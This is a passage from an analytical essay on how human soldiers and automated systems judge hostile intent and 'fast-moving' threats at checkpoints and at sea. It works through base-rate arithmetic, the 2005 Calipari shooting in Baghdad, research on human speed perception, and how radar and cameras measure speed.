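Capability is usually easier to observe than intention, and it rules out many vessels as threats at sea, but it ruled out far fewer people in Afghanistan. A senior military lawyer told Gaston that in 2002 troops looked for a man with a weapon, but later a mobile phone, bulky clothes or a family car could each be part of an attack. When nearly everyone has the capability to attack, troops have to judge by intention alone.

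The handbook also recommends ways to test an approaching force. A crew can call it on the radio, use lights or noise, put up barriers, or fire warning shots. A ship can change course and speed and watch whether the other vessel adjusts to stay on an attack profile. It can also illuminate the other side with fire-control radar, which aims weapons. But the handbook lists radar illumination as a hostile sign too, so a machine on the other ship using the same handbook could record the test as evidence of hostile intent and respond in kind.

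Hostile intent can also end, and the US rules authorise self-defence only while the other force continues to commit hostile acts or show hostile intent. A machine therefore needs a criterion for removing the label, such as the boat turning away and staying away for a minute, as well as one for applying it.

Officials sometimes avoid the inference by naming a behaviour as the threat, as the US guidance of December 2025 does with drone surveillance of military sites. Brigadier General Matt Ross, who leads the task force in charge, went further in a statement quoted by Smith (2026) in *DOW Task Force Issues Updated Counter-UAS Guidance for Homeland Installations*, saying that "unauthorized drone flights are a surveillance threat". Ross's version is much easier to program because radar can detect a flight, whereas surveillance is a purpose that has to be inferred. However, his version also covers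 accidental flights, such as when a teenager loses control of a toy drone.

### Warnings as a way of producing evidence

Soldiers at a checkpoint can warn a driver and watch the response instead of waiting for indicators to appear. This procedure, called escalation of force, was originally meant to limit the force used against somebody already known to be a threat, such as a rioter with a club. Lieutenant Colonel Randall Bagwell, a US Army lawyer, explains in The Army Lawyer (2008) that soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan were too often shooting people who posed no threat. The Army therefore adapted the procedure to identify who was a threat. Bagwell wanted to rename it the "threat assessment process" so that soldiers would stop confusing the two uses.

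The version that the Harvard clinic describes has five steps:

1. Shout, or use hand signals or an air horn.
2. Shock the driver with a spotlight or a dazzling laser.
3. Show the weapon and the intention to use it.
4. Observe again, for a split second, and reconsider.
5. Shoot to disable or eliminate the threat.

The first three steps give the driver reasons to stop. Most harmless drivers who notice them will stop, so a car that brakes is probably harmless. Sergeant Graham Phillips, who served in Iraq, told the clinic that pointing a laser at the road in front of a car usually stopped it, and that pointing the laser at the windscreen usually stopped the cars that kept going.

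Intent is difficult to judge when a driver keeps approaching a checkpoint after a warning shot. An Army lawyer said soldiers conclude that the driver has seen the shot, knows the rules and is breaking them on purpose. Each of these assumptions can be wrong. In about 50 interviews, the clinic's researchers heard many innocent reasons for not stopping. Some drivers didn't know how checkpoints worked. Others had faulty brakes, had the radio on, were using a phone, were drunk, or were driving without their glasses. One was rushing a pregnant woman to hospital. An officer estimated that "nine times out of ten" people who came too close weren't paying attention. That is one man's impression, but it suggests that failing to stop after a warning is much weaker evidence of hostile intent than the lawyer's account implies.

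A machine could help by recording whether the driver had a fair chance to notice the signal. It might log the distance at which the spotlight came on, the sun's position and whether the car's windows were closed. Without such data, "failed to respond" covers both drivers who refused and drivers who did not know they were being signalled.

Warnings and raids can also provoke behaviour that soldiers take as hostile. People shout or run when strangers break down their door at night. A former senior US commander told Gaston that a woman who shone a light on the troops entering her home would be showing hostile intent, because she was "illuminating" them to the enemy. She might equally want to see who was there. The US air rules guard against a similar effect by telling pilots to avoid startling the crew of an aircraft they intercept.

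Some civilians learned to show soldiers that they were not a threat. A photograph from Sangin in October 2009, which Gaston reproduces, shows boys lifting their shirts to prove to a British patrol that they had no suicide vests. This works only for people who know what the soldiers are looking for.

### What the Afghan casualty figures cover

The UN mission in Afghanistan counted civilians killed by pro-government forces (US, other international and Afghan). The clinic added up the mission's annual figures for 2008 to 2013 by type of operation.

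| Type of operation | Civilian deaths | Share of total | First and last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation of force | 205 | 7% | 41 in 2008, 31 in 2013 |
| Searches and night raids | 332 | 11.3% | 98 in 2009, 37 in 2013 |
| Air strikes | 1,513 | 51.6% | 552 in 2008, 118 in 2013 |
| Other | 881 | 30.1% | |
| Total | 2,931 | 100% | 828 in 2008, 341 in 2013 |

These figures are not counts of misjudged intent, because planned air strikes may have hit the wrong house on bad intelligence, and some strikes killed bystanders near a real attacker. The search figures start only in 2009, and the UN thought they were too low. The clinic chose the three named types because they often involve judgements of hostile intent.

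After a joint operation in December 2010 killed 15 people, NATO investigators found that seven were civilians who had died because of perceived hostile intent. The clinic wants the military to count such deaths separately. The same records would help engineers, but they would have to cover vehicles that soldiers let through as well as those they shot at. Otherwise, nobody could calculate how often an indicator appears among harmless drivers.

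There is more direct evidence that the indicators performed badly at checkpoints and around convoys. Oppel (2010), in *Tighter Rules Fail to Stem Deaths of Innocent Afghans at Checkpoints*, reported that American and NATO troops had killed 30 Afghans and wounded 80 in checkpoint and convoy shootings since the previous summer, and that none of the victims proved to be a danger. General Stanley McChrystal, then the commander in Afghanistan, told troops that he knew of no case in his nine months there in which they had fired on a vehicle, hurt someone, and then found a bomb or weapons in it. Many of the vehicles contained families, according to his full remarks in Talking Points Memo's *Candor*. His statement leaves out attackers who got through and those whom warnings deterred, but it still shows a very poor record for the final decision to shoot.

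### One hostile vehicle in a thousand

Arithmetic shows how careful soldiers with a good indicator could end up with such a record. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one approaching vehicle in 1,000 is hostile, and that an indicator, such as failing to slow down at a sign, appears in 90% of hostile approaches and 5% of harmless ones. Many people would call that indicator reliable.

Out of 100,000 vehicles, 100 are hostile and 99,900 are harmless. The indicator appears in 90 of the hostile vehicles and 4,995 of the harmless ones. So if $H$ means that a vehicle is hostile and $E$ that it shows the indicator, the chance that a vehicle showing it is hostile is

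$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{90}{90 + 4995} \approx 0.018,$$

or about 1.8%. The indicator has made hostility almost 18 times as likely as before, but it was so unlikely to begin with that more than 98% of the vehicles showing it are harmless. People often confuse the 90% with the answer. It is the chance that a hostile vehicle shows the indicator, which is a different question.

A second indicator with the same rates helps a great deal if it is independent of the first, meaning that among both harmless and hostile vehicles, those that show one are no more likely than the rest to show the other. Then 81 hostile vehicles and about 250 harmless ones show both, and the chance that a vehicle showing both is hostile rises to 24%. Requiring both also means missing 19 of the 100 hostile vehicles instead of 10.

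Real indicators often share a cause. A driver with bad brakes, for example, fails both to slow at the sign and to stop for the spotlight. If 80% of the harmless vehicles that show the first indicator also show the second, and the figure for hostile vehicles stays at 90%, the second indicator adds almost no evidence of hostile intent.

| Evidence | Hostile vehicles showing it | Harmless vehicles showing it | Chance of hostility |
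|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Two independent indicators | 81 | 250 | 24% |
| Three independent indicators | 73 | 12 | 85% |
| Two overlapping indicators | 81 | 3,996 | 2.0% |

A machine that treats the overlapping pair as independent will report 24% when the correct answer is 2%. Networks that combine indicators can represent this overlap, but only with data on how often the indicators occur together.

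The operator and the machine can together count the same evidence twice. If the machine flags a car because it is not slowing down, and the operator looks up and agrees that it is not slowing down, they still have only one piece of evidence, even though their agreement feels like confirmation. The operator adds evidence only by noticing a different fact, such as children in the back seat or a driver looking down at a phone.

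The starting rate matters just as much. If intelligence officers warn of a car bomb and one vehicle in 20 on that road is now hostile, the single indicator gives a probability of about 49%. An operator who attended the briefing and a machine still set to one in 1,000 will judge the same car differently, even with identical definitions and video. A German commander quoted by Gaston taught junior soldiers to ask what else a suspicious act could be, since a man digging might be planting a bomb or making an irrigation ditch. The likelihood of each depends partly on how common ditches are in that valley.

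### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Soldiers can fairly reply that 1.8% is not a small risk if the vehicle contains a bomb. A missed attack may kill many people, so it might be right to act on a suspicion that is probably mistaken. Let $M$ be the harm from a miss and $F$ the harm from a false alarm. If the only choices are to shoot or do nothing, and shooting always stops an attack, then shooting at a vehicle with probability $p$ of being hostile does less expected harm when

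$$pM > (1-p)F.$$

If the chance of an attack is 1.8%, firing does less expected harm than holding fire only when a miss is more than about 55 times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose a boat shows the same indicator near a warship with a crew of 300. If an attack would kill the whole crew and a mistaken shot would kill four fishermen, the ratio is 75, so counting lives favours firing. But over 100,000 approaches, the ship would destroy 4,995 harmless boats and kill almost 20,000 people in order to stop 90 attacks. It is hard to imagine a navy defending that policy, even if the count of lives favours it.

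The calculation also leaves out less drastic responses. Radioing a harmless boat has almost no downside, so a 1.8% chance of an attack is ample reason to do it. A warning shot needs somewhat better evidence, and lethal fire needs much better evidence. If the machine labels a boat "hostile" when the evidence justifies only a radio call, and the operator takes the label to mean that firing is justified, the operator may fire on a harmless boat. The machine should therefore report which response its evidence supports.

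Some officers object to the warnings themselves. An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (2005) calls the advice to "Shout, Shove, Show your weapon, Shoot" tactically unsound and legally unnecessary. It praises a commander in Iraq who authorised deadly force against any threat of death or serious injury. The objection is reasonable when an attacker is so close that a shout would use up the last chance to respond. Cole and colleagues allow for this by requiring graduated force only when time and circumstances permit. But somebody applying the commander's rule must still decide whether an approaching car is a threat, and the warnings were meant to help with that decision.

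The law also sets a limit that is missing from the calculation of expected harm. In the Sanremo handbook, hostile intent requires a "reasonable belief" that an attack is imminent, and few people would say a 1.8% chance supports that belief, however terrible the attack. The handbook gives no percentage for a reasonable belief, so a programmer who needs one has to get both it and the starting rate for the calculation from someone with the authority to choose them.

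## "Fast-moving": compared with what, and by which measure

A machine can apply a rule for "fast-moving threats", like the one Wray and colleagues describe, only if someone specifies what to compare a threat's speed with and which measure of speed to use. Human crews rarely spell out either.

### What "fast" leaves unsaid

Linguists class "fast" as a gradable adjective, because one object can be faster than another. Its meaning depends on a scale (speed), a comparison class (the group of objects the speaker has in mind) and a standard (the point on the scale where "fast" begins for that group). If $s(x)$ is the speed of object $x$ and $\theta_K$ is the standard for comparison class $K$, then $x$ is fast when

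$$s(x) \ge \theta_K.$$

Speakers usually say only "fast" and leave listeners to infer the comparison class and the standard from context. The linguist Christopher Kennedy makes the same point about "expensive", whose standard is much higher in a conversation about space missions.

Whether a speed counts as fast depends on what is moving. A person running at 6 metres per second is fast for a pedestrian, but a speedboat at the same speed is slow. The boat is fast at 20 metres per second, or about 39 knots, but an airliner could not stay in the air at that speed. Airliners cruise at roughly 250 metres per second, which is slow for a missile, since some anti-ship missiles fly at more than twice the speed of sound. A ship that uses a single threshold of 250 metres per second for everything will therefore flag some airliners and no speedboats.

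According to Kennedy, researchers broadly agree that the standard shifts with context, but they do not agree on how context and grammar fix its value. Since linguistics has no formula for choosing the standard, somebody has to choose the number a machine will use.

"Fast for its kind" also depends on classifying the object first, which can become circular. For example, software might use speed to classify an unknown track as a missile, then compare it with other missiles and not label it as fast. The classification would be reasonable, but it would prevent the warning. A sensible design would identify the object from other evidence, such as its size or radio signals, or use a measure that doesn't depend on type.

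Robert van Rooij explains in *Vagueness and linguistics* that a vague word also still applies after a small change in what it describes. If a boat at 20 metres per second is fast, one at 19.9 surely is too. Repeating that step 200 times would make a stationary boat fast. Any threshold has to stop this reasoning at some speed, and the choice of speed will look arbitrary.

Drafters can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing another word. Van Rooij contrasts relative adjectives such as "tall" with absolute ones such as "flat". "Approaching" behaves more like an absolute term, because any closing speed above zero is enough, whatever the object. A machine can therefore apply it without a comparison class, though it needs a small allowance for sensor noise. A rule about "approaching boats within two kilometres" may do what the commander wanted from "fast-moving boats", with one less number to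 agree on.

### Four tracks in four different orders

"Speed" may mean ground speed (how fast an object moves over the earth's surface) or closing speed (how fast it approaches the defended point). People also call an object fast because it will arrive soon, is accelerating, or is moving unusually quickly for its type.

None of these shows whether the object will come near the ship. For that, navigators use the closest point of approach, the place where the object will be nearest if it and the ship both hold their present course and speed. Let $\mathbf{p}$ be the object's position relative to the ship and $\mathbf{v}$ its velocity relative to the ship. The time until the closest approach, and the distance at that moment, are

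$$t_{\text{CPA}} = -\frac{\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{|\mathbf{v}|^2}, \qquad d_{\text{CPA}} = |\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{v}\,t_{\text{CPA}}|.$$

A negative time means that the object has already passed its nearest point and is moving away.

The table applies these measures to four invented tracks near a stationary ship. The last column shows each object's speed divided by the usual speed for its type.

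| Track | Distance now | Ground speed | Closing speed | Closest approach | Acceleration | Speed ÷ usual speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 25 km | 240 m/s | 192 m/s | 15 km, in 83 s | 0 | 1.0 |
| Cruise missile | 21 km | 210 m/s | 210 m/s | 0 km, in 100 s | 0 | 0.84 |
| Speedboat | 1.2 km | 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 0 km, in 60 s | 0 | 1.0 |
| Trawler | 3 km | 9 m/s | 9 m/s | 0 km, in 333 s | 0.1 m/s² | 1.8 |

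The airliner is fastest over the ground, the missile is closing fastest, and the speedboat will arrive first. The trawler ranks last on all three measures, but it is the only one accelerating and the only one moving much faster than usual for its type. An operator and a machine could each rank these tracks correctly by "speed" but use different measures, and so send the only available helicopter to different places.

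Time to arrival is the best measure for deciding what to deal with first, provided that the object will come close enough to matter. That condition excludes the airliner, which never comes within 15 kilometres. Without it, software that divides distance by closing speed will predict that the airliner arrives in 130 seconds. The last-chance rule for "imminent" can use the same measure, comparing the time to arrival with the time the defender needs to respond.

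Ground speed is useful for other tasks, such as judging whether an interceptor can catch an aircraft or how large an area to search after losing sight of it. Closing speed helps a crew calculate when a target will enter a weapon's range, but it is misleading for crossing aircraft such as the airliner, whose closing speed falls to zero at its closest approach.

Acceleration matters most after a warning, because it can show whether the driver or pilot responded. It also makes forecasts that assume constant speed less accurate. If the trawler kept accelerating at the rate in the table, it would arrive in 171 seconds instead of 333. No ordinary trawler could do that, which suggests that the label "trawler" is wrong. A speed that is unusual for the type is also a reason to recheck what the object is and what it is doing, but it doesn't reliably show which object will arrive first.

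### The car on the airport ramp

Much can depend on a speed that nobody measured, as it did in a shooting in Baghdad on the evening of March 4, 2005. US soldiers fired on a Toyota carrying Nicola Calipari, an Italian intelligence officer, and Giuliana Sgrena, a journalist whose release from kidnappers he had just secured. They killed Calipari and wounded Sgrena and the driver, Andrea Carpani. The United States and Italy investigated together but published separate reports. According to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Baghdad shooting highlights checkpoint shortcomings* (2005), the US investigators found that the soldiers had followed their rules of engagement, while the Italians partly blamed stress, inexperience and fatigue.

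The soldiers were blocking a curved ramp that led to the airport road. Grillotalpa's *Verbale Calipari* (2005), an Italian blog's copy of the US report, describes the layout. The soldiers had chosen a concrete overpass support as their Alert Line and a light pole further along as their Warning Line. The blocking vehicle stood about 112 metres past the Alert Line. Its gunner, Specialist Mario Lozano, was to shine a spotlight on approaching cars as early as possible, and a gunner in a second vehicle was to point a green laser at the windscreen by the time a car reached the Alert Line. The soldiers had also reviewed when to fire warning shots. They had agreed on distances, but the account of their instructions contains no speed limit.

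In the US account, Lozano first saw the car about 140 metres away and shone a light on it before it reached the Alert Line. He fired a short warning burst at the Warning Line, and when the car kept its speed he fired at the car itself. Italian investigators objected that no signs told drivers about the roadblock. Sophie Arie reports in *Dueling views of the Sgrena shooting* that, according to the US, the signs were in storage and the soldiers thought three concrete barriers were enough. Carpani said the light and the gunfire came only seconds apart.

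The two accounts are closer on that last point than they look. The US investigators estimated that about four seconds passed between the first and last rounds, and no more than seven between the car crossing the Alert Line and stopping. So the warning burst must have come within about three seconds of the car crossing the line. At 80 kilometres per hour, the car would have been under the spotlight for little more than a second before the burst. A driver needs a second or two to notice a light and move a foot to the brake, so an unchanged speed over that time is weak evidence that the driver was refusing to stop.

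The speed estimates come from different people and different parts of the road.

| Whose figure | Speed | Where the car was | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two gunners | More than 80 km/h | Approaching the Alert Line | Judged by eye |
| Staff Sergeant Michael Brown | 80 km/h | Past the Warning Line | Judged by eye, with police training |
| Carpani, in the US report | 70 to 80 km/h | Leaving the main road | Recollection, without checking the speedometer |
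| Carpani and Sgrena, in the Italian report | About 70 km/h, then slower | 1,200 m before the roadblock | Recollection |
| Experts in the Rome criminal inquiry | 60 to 65 km/h | Where the first bullet hit | Examination of the car |

The experts' figure comes from Progress Pond, a blog that summarised an article in Sgrena's newspaper, *il manifesto*. Sgrena's *The Lies of Mario Lozano* (CounterPunch, 2007) also cites the experts for a top speed of 65 kilometres per hour, but she was a party to the case, so this is not independent confirmation. Italy's foreign minister had earlier put the speed at no more than 40 kilometres per hour, according to VOA.

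Some of these figures could be true at the same time, because a car can leave a main road at 75 kilometres per hour and slow to 65 on the ramp. A reported speed therefore needs a location. The estimates by eye have other weaknesses besides the usual errors in judging speed at night. Brown, a New York police officer, had been standing with his back to the ramp. The Italian investigators found that soldiers' estimates ranged from 50 to 80 miles per hour (80 to 129 kilometres per hour) and thought that emotion had influenced the estimates.

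The two sides also compared the car's speed with different things. The soldiers compared it with the 15 to 30 vehicles they had already turned around that evening, and thought it was faster than all of them. Carpani and Sgrena considered about 70 kilometres per hour a "normal speed" on a road they believed was open. Brown judged the speed against the curve, and thought the car was going too fast to stay on it. They could all have agreed on the car's speed and still disagreed about whether it was fast.

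Neither government could check the number properly, because soldiers had moved the vehicles soon after the shooting. The Italian investigators said this made it impossible to establish the car's speed, its stopping distance or the paths of the bullets. Salon (2005), quoting the Washington Post, reports that they dismissed the US claim of speeding because it rested on soldiers' testimony rather than an examination of the scene. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Italy feud at center of trial* points out that the Italians' lower figure also rested on testimony, from Sgrena and the driver.

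The surviving distances and times are not enough to choose between the main estimates of the car's speed. The car stopped beside the first barrier, about 75 metres past the Alert Line. Suppose it braked at the last possible moment, at 5 metres per second squared, which is a plausible rate for a wet road. It would then have covered this stretch in about 5.6 seconds if it entered at 80 kilometres per hour, or about 6.0 seconds if it entered at 65. Both times fit within the US limit of seven seconds. At 40 kilometres per hour it would have needed nearly eight seconds, which counts somewhat against the foreign minister's figure, but the seven-second limit is also an estimate.

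A radar speed gun with a recording would have settled several of these disputes by showing how fast the car was going at each line and whether it slowed when the light came on. It might also have shown whether the car sped up. One US soldier understood Carpani to say, in Spanish, that he had heard shots, panicked and accelerated, but the Italians thought the soldier had misunderstood him. If a speed threshold had been set beforehand, the recording would also have shown whether the car counted as fast under the soldiers' own rule.

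But a recorded speed would not have shown whether Carpani understood the light as an order to stop. The Italian investigators went further and wrote that "The speed does not seem relevant insofar as there were no warning signals" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2005). If the spotlight and laser count as signals, however, speed was relevant, because it determined how long Carpani had to react to them. A speed gun also could not have shown that the soldiers no longer needed to be there. They were holding the ramp for the US ambassador's convoy, which had reached its destination about half an hour before the shooting, but they had not been told because of a communications failure.

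No court resolved the question of speed. Italian prosecutors charged Lozano with murder, but a Rome court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, according to JURIST's *Italy court dismisses murder case against US soldier accused in Iraq shooting* (2007).

### A definition for a roadblock

Suppose a machine watches a similar ramp and advises the operator, who decides how to respond. The operator needs to know whether the driver of an approaching car can still stop in time. "Fast-moving" could therefore be defined by stopping distance, without deciding what speed is normal for the road.

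A car travelling at speed $v$ covers $v t_r$ during the driver's reaction time $t_r$, and another $v^2/2a$ while braking at a rate $a$. If $d$ is the distance left to a marked stop line, the car is fast-moving when

$$v t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a} > d.$$

The numbers in this model definition are illustrative, and a real unit would have to test them on its own road.

| Part | Definition of "fast-moving" at the roadblock |
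|---|---|
| Quantity | The distance the car needs to stop, calculated from its speed along the road, compared with the distance left |
| Instrument | A radar that measures speed and distance ten times a second and records every reading |
| Reference point | A lit stop line 40 metres in front of the blocking vehicle |
| Threshold | The distance needed exceeds the distance left, assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s² |
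| Time window | Five readings in a row, or half a second |
| Missing data | After half a second without a reading, remove the label, show "speed unknown" and alert the operator |

The label means the driver needs a stronger warning at once. It is neither a finding of hostile intent nor authorisation to shoot.

The Baghdad ramp had no stop line. Human Rights Watch (2005) found that US procedures required one at checkpoints but not at blocking positions like this one. With a line 40 metres in front of the blocking vehicle, a car at the Alert Line would have had 72 metres left. At 80 kilometres per hour it needs 83 metres to stop, so it would count as fast-moving. At 65 it needs 60 metres, so it would not count until it had travelled another 12 metres, about 0.7 seconds later if it held its speed. Under this definition, the difference between the soldiers' estimate and the experts' would have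 changed the timing of the warning by less than a second.

Under this definition, a car travelling at 10 kilometres per hour, which needs 5 metres to stop, counts as "fast-moving" once it is 4 metres from the line. The calculation is right, since the car probably will cross the line, but no soldier would call it fast-moving. An operator who hears the term without looking at the screen may picture a charging vehicle. The unit could add a minimum speed of 30 kilometres per hour or rename the label "unable to stop".

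A loaded lorry causes a more dangerous error. At 60 kilometres per hour and 60 metres from the line, it is not fast-moving under the definition, because an average car could stop in 53 metres. But if the lorry can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs 71 metres and will overrun the line even if its driver reacts normally. The definition still depends on a comparison class, because its braking rate assumes a car. A separate rate for lorries would correct the calculation, but the machine would first have to recognise a lorry at night from its headlights alone.

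## What people perceive and what sensors measure

The radar in the roadblock definition measures a car's speed, while the operator beside it judges by eye how fast the car is approaching. If they disagree, one may be wrong, or each may be right about a different quantity. Wray and colleagues give no measurements of this gap between people and machines, but experiments on human vision and the geometry of sensors provide some.

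### Angular speed and growing images

An eye cannot measure metres per second. It receives an image that moves through some angle each second. If an object crosses the line of sight at speed $v$ and distance $r$, its angular speed $\omega$, in radians per second, is

$$\omega = \frac{v}{r}.$$

At a given speed, halving an object's distance doubles its angular speed, so an observer has to allow for distance to judge the true speed. People do this imperfectly. *The effect of contrast on pedestrians' perception of vehicle speed* (Sudkamp and Souto, 2023) reviews evidence that near objects can seem to move faster than distant ones travelling at the same speed.

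An object coming straight at the observer hardly moves sideways, but its image grows. If the object has width $W$ and closing speed $c$, its image covers an angle $\theta \approx W/r$ and grows at the rate $\dot\theta \approx Wc/r^2$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{\theta}{\dot\theta} \approx \frac{r}{c},$$

which is the time to contact if the closing speed stays constant. Researchers call this ratio tau. The width has cancelled out, so in principle an observer can tell when a car will arrive without knowing its size, distance or speed. For a car 2 metres wide, 80 metres away and closing at 20 metres per second, the image covers 1.4 degrees and grows by 0.36 degrees per second, which gives four seconds.

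At longer distances the cue is useless. Suppose the boat from the discussion of "imminent", 133 seconds from firing range, is 3 metres wide and 2,000 metres from the observer. Its image grows by less than a thousandth of a degree per second, too slowly for anyone to notice. A lookout can tell that the boat is there and roughly where it is heading, but needs an instrument to determine its time to arrival.

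### How well people judge speed and arrival

People estimate speed badly, even at short range. *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (Loftus and Palmer, 1974) cites a test in which Air Force personnel watched a car moving at 12 miles per hour. Although they knew beforehand that they would be asked about its speed, their estimates ranged from 10 to 50 miles per hour.

Loftus and Palmer tested whether the wording of a question affects estimates of speed. They showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit", "smashed into", "collided with", "bumped" or "contacted" each other, with nine students for each verb. The average estimate was 31.8 miles per hour for "contacted", 34.0 for "hit" and 40.8 for "smashed into". The true speed made less difference than the verb. Four of the films showed staged crashes, and the average estimate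 was 37.7 for the crash at 20 miles per hour, 36.2 for the one at 30, and 39.7 and 36.1 for the two at 40.

In a further experiment, 150 students watched a film and came back a week later. Of the 50 who had been asked about speed with the word "smashed", 16 remembered broken glass, although the film showed none. So did seven of the 50 who had been asked with "hit" and six of the 50 who weren't asked about speed.

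The effect of the verb may be less dependable than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Reconstruction of automobile destruction*, an entry in an online replication record, lists one later attempt, from 2017, in which Goldschmied and colleagues used a collision in sport and found no effect of wording. Because the setting differed, this result does not refute the original, but the original's groups of nine students are weak evidence of what a trained crew will do. Asking "How fast is track 313 closing?" without the word "attacking" is still an easy precaution. The finding that estimates barely followed the true speeds is more worrying for anyone who plans to rely on human reports.

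Fear might also distort these judgements. Vagnoni, Lourenco and Longo (2012), in *Threat modulates perception of looming visual stimuli*, showed people pictures of animals that grew for one second, as if approaching, and then vanished. Participants imagined the animal still coming and pressed a button when they thought it would hit them. They expected snakes and spiders to arrive sooner than butterflies and rabbits, though the images grew at the same rate. The gap was larger among people who were more afraid of the animals, and it disappeared when the researchers scrambled the pictures, so colour or brightness alone does not explain it.

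Later work has made this effect look small and its cause uncertain. Li, Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *The role of arousal in the estimation of time‐to‐collision of threatening stimuli*, repeated the task with 20 students. The threatening animals again seemed to arrive sooner, but by only 70 milliseconds in about 3.5 seconds, or 2%. In a second group of 20 students, estimated arrival times did not differ significantly between the threatening animals and food or banknotes that people had rated about equally arousing. A third group gave similar estimates for angry, happy and neutral faces. Arousal may therefore matter more than threat, although the students did not expect angry or happy faces any sooner than neutral ones, which are less arousing.

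A larger experiment with the same animal task did not settle the question. Han, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Vasopressin and angiotensin II pathways differentially modulate human fear response dynamics*, tested 111 volunteers, two-thirds of whom had taken an active drug. Participants generally expected the animals too early. Threat seemed to make longer waits feel shorter still, but the result was borderline (p = 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold).

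The students in Li's study also made an error much larger than the threat effect. Their average estimates differed by less than 0.4 seconds, although the true arrival times ranged from three to five seconds. They could tell which arrivals were later, but not by how much. An operator judging by eye may therefore give nearly the same answer for a car three seconds away as for one five seconds away.

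People also make predictable errors in judging when an object will arrive, depending on its acceleration and size. *A binary acceleration signal reduces overestimation in pedestrians' visual time-to-collision estimation* found that people judge an accelerating vehicle as though its speed were constant, and so expect it to arrive later than it does. If a car is 60 metres away, moving at 10 metres per second and gaining 3 metres per second every second, somebody who ignores the acceleration will expect it in 6 seconds, but it will arrive in 3.8. *Camera–Monitor Systems as An Opportunity to Compensate for Perceptual Errors* (Wögerbauer, Hecht and Wessels, 2023) describes a tendency to expect large objects too early and small ones too late. If this carries over to air defence, crews will overrate the urgency of an airliner and underrate that of a small drone.

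### Fog, dirty glass and apparent speed

*Foggy perception slows us down* (Pretto, Bresciani and colleagues, 2012) reports that simulated fog made speeds look higher than they were, and that drivers slowed down in it. The simulation hid distant objects more than near ones, as real fog does. Earlier experiments had reduced contrast equally across the whole scene, which made speeds look lower, so researchers thought for years that fog led people to drive too fast.

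Twelve experienced drivers in a simulator compared a clear scene with one of reduced visibility and chose the one that seemed faster. The researchers adjusted the speed of the second scene until both seemed equally fast. Sudkamp and Souto later used a similar method for people standing at the roadside, which is closer to a soldier's position at a checkpoint. They analysed answers from 80 online participants, who compared approaching cars with one driving at 50 kilometres per hour in clear air. In the table, a figure below the one for clear air means that the scene or car looked faster than it really was.

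| Visibility | Drivers judging their own speed (Pretto and colleagues) | Bystanders judging an approaching car (Sudkamp and Souto) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 65.0 km/h | 49.3 km/h |
| Lighter fog | 54.7 km/h | 46.5 km/h |
| Thicker fog | 41.7 km/h | 48.0 km/h |
| Uniformly low contrast | 95.5 km/h (moderate), 95.2 km/h (severe) | 53.5 km/h |

The bystanders' errors go in the same directions as the drivers' but are far smaller, and the difference between thicker fog and clear air was not significant. A supervised experiment with 31 students confirmed the effect of lighter fog, and adding trees or road markings did not remove it. Nobody has settled why the effect occurs. The leading explanation for drivers is that fog hides the slow-moving centre of the view and leaves the fast-moving edges visible. That explanation cannot apply to someone watching a single car.

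Pretto and colleagues compare uniformly low contrast to looking through a dirty or misted windscreen. So a gunner behind dirty glass may underestimate a car's speed, while a sentry in fog may overestimate it. Fog hardly affects most radars, and the roadblock radar would measure the same speed in either case.

### How machines get a speed

Doppler radar measures speed from a change in frequency. Waves that bounce off an approaching object return at a slightly higher frequency, and waves from a receding one at a lower frequency. For a radar with wavelength $\lambda$, the shift is

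$$f = \frac{2c}{\lambda}.$$

An aircraft closing at 250 metres per second shifts the signal of a radar with a 3-centimetre wavelength by about 16,700 hertz, which a receiver can measure very precisely. But the shift depends only on $c$, the part of the motion along the line between radar and object. If $\phi$ is the angle between that line and the object's course, then $c = v\cos\phi$. At 60 degrees the radar measures half the true speed, and at 90 degrees it measures zero. At the roadblock, a radar 10 metres to the side of the road will measure a car doing 20 metres per second as 17.9 when the car has 20 metres to go before passing it. Since the definition uses speed along the road, the software has to correct for the angle.

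A tracker can calculate velocity in any direction, including sideways, by dividing the change in position between readings by the time between them, but this magnifies errors. If a radar measures direction to within 0.1 degrees, the sideways error at 10 kilometres is about 17 metres, and a speed calculated from two readings one second apart will typically be wrong by 25 metres per second.

Trackers therefore smooth the readings. One simple method fits a straight line through the last eleven positions, taken over ten seconds, which reduces the typical speed error to less than 2 metres per second. But the slope of that line gives the speed at the middle of the period, five seconds ago. If the aircraft has been gaining 5 metres per second every second, the displayed speed is 25 metres per second too low, an error as large as the random one that smoothing reduced. More advanced trackers, such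 as Kalman filters, predict each new position from an assumed pattern of motion and correct the prediction when the reading arrives. If the designers assumed constant speed, the software will also register acceleration late, much as people do.

An ordinary camera measures angles, like the eye. A video camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view has 32 pixels per degree. Software counts how many pixels an object moves between frames, converts that to degrees, and multiplies by the frame rate to get an angular speed. It then needs a distance to calculate the speed in metres per second. If the distance estimate is 20% too high, the speed is also 20% too high. At a low frame rate, a nearby car may move so far between frames that the software identifies it as a new object.

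Processing, the data link and how often the display updates all add further delays. If these total two seconds, an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second is 500 metres beyond its position on the screen.

### An aircraft and a car at the moment of crossing

An aircraft passes 10 kilometres away at 250 metres per second, and a car passes 50 metres away at 10 metres per second. At its nearest point, each is moving exactly sideways.

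| Measure | Aircraft | Car |
|---|---|---|
| True speed | 250 m/s | 10 m/s |
| Angular speed | 1.4 degrees per second | 11.5 degrees per second |
| Growth of the image | 0 | 0 |
| Doppler speed | 0 | 0 |
| Movement on the camera, at 30 frames per second | 1.5 pixels per frame | 12 pixels per frame |
| Speed from successive positions | About 250 m/s | About 10 m/s |

The aircraft is 25 times as fast as the car, but its image moves only an eighth as fast. An observer who judged by angular speed alone would think the car was faster. Doppler radar would not distinguish the two from each other or from a parked lorry. Only the tracker comes close to the true speeds, and it needs several seconds of readings.

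A small drone flying across the camera's view at 25 metres per second, 1 kilometre away, also moves at 1.4 degrees per second. Without a distance measurement, software cannot distinguish a slow drone nearby from a fast jet far away from angular speed alone.

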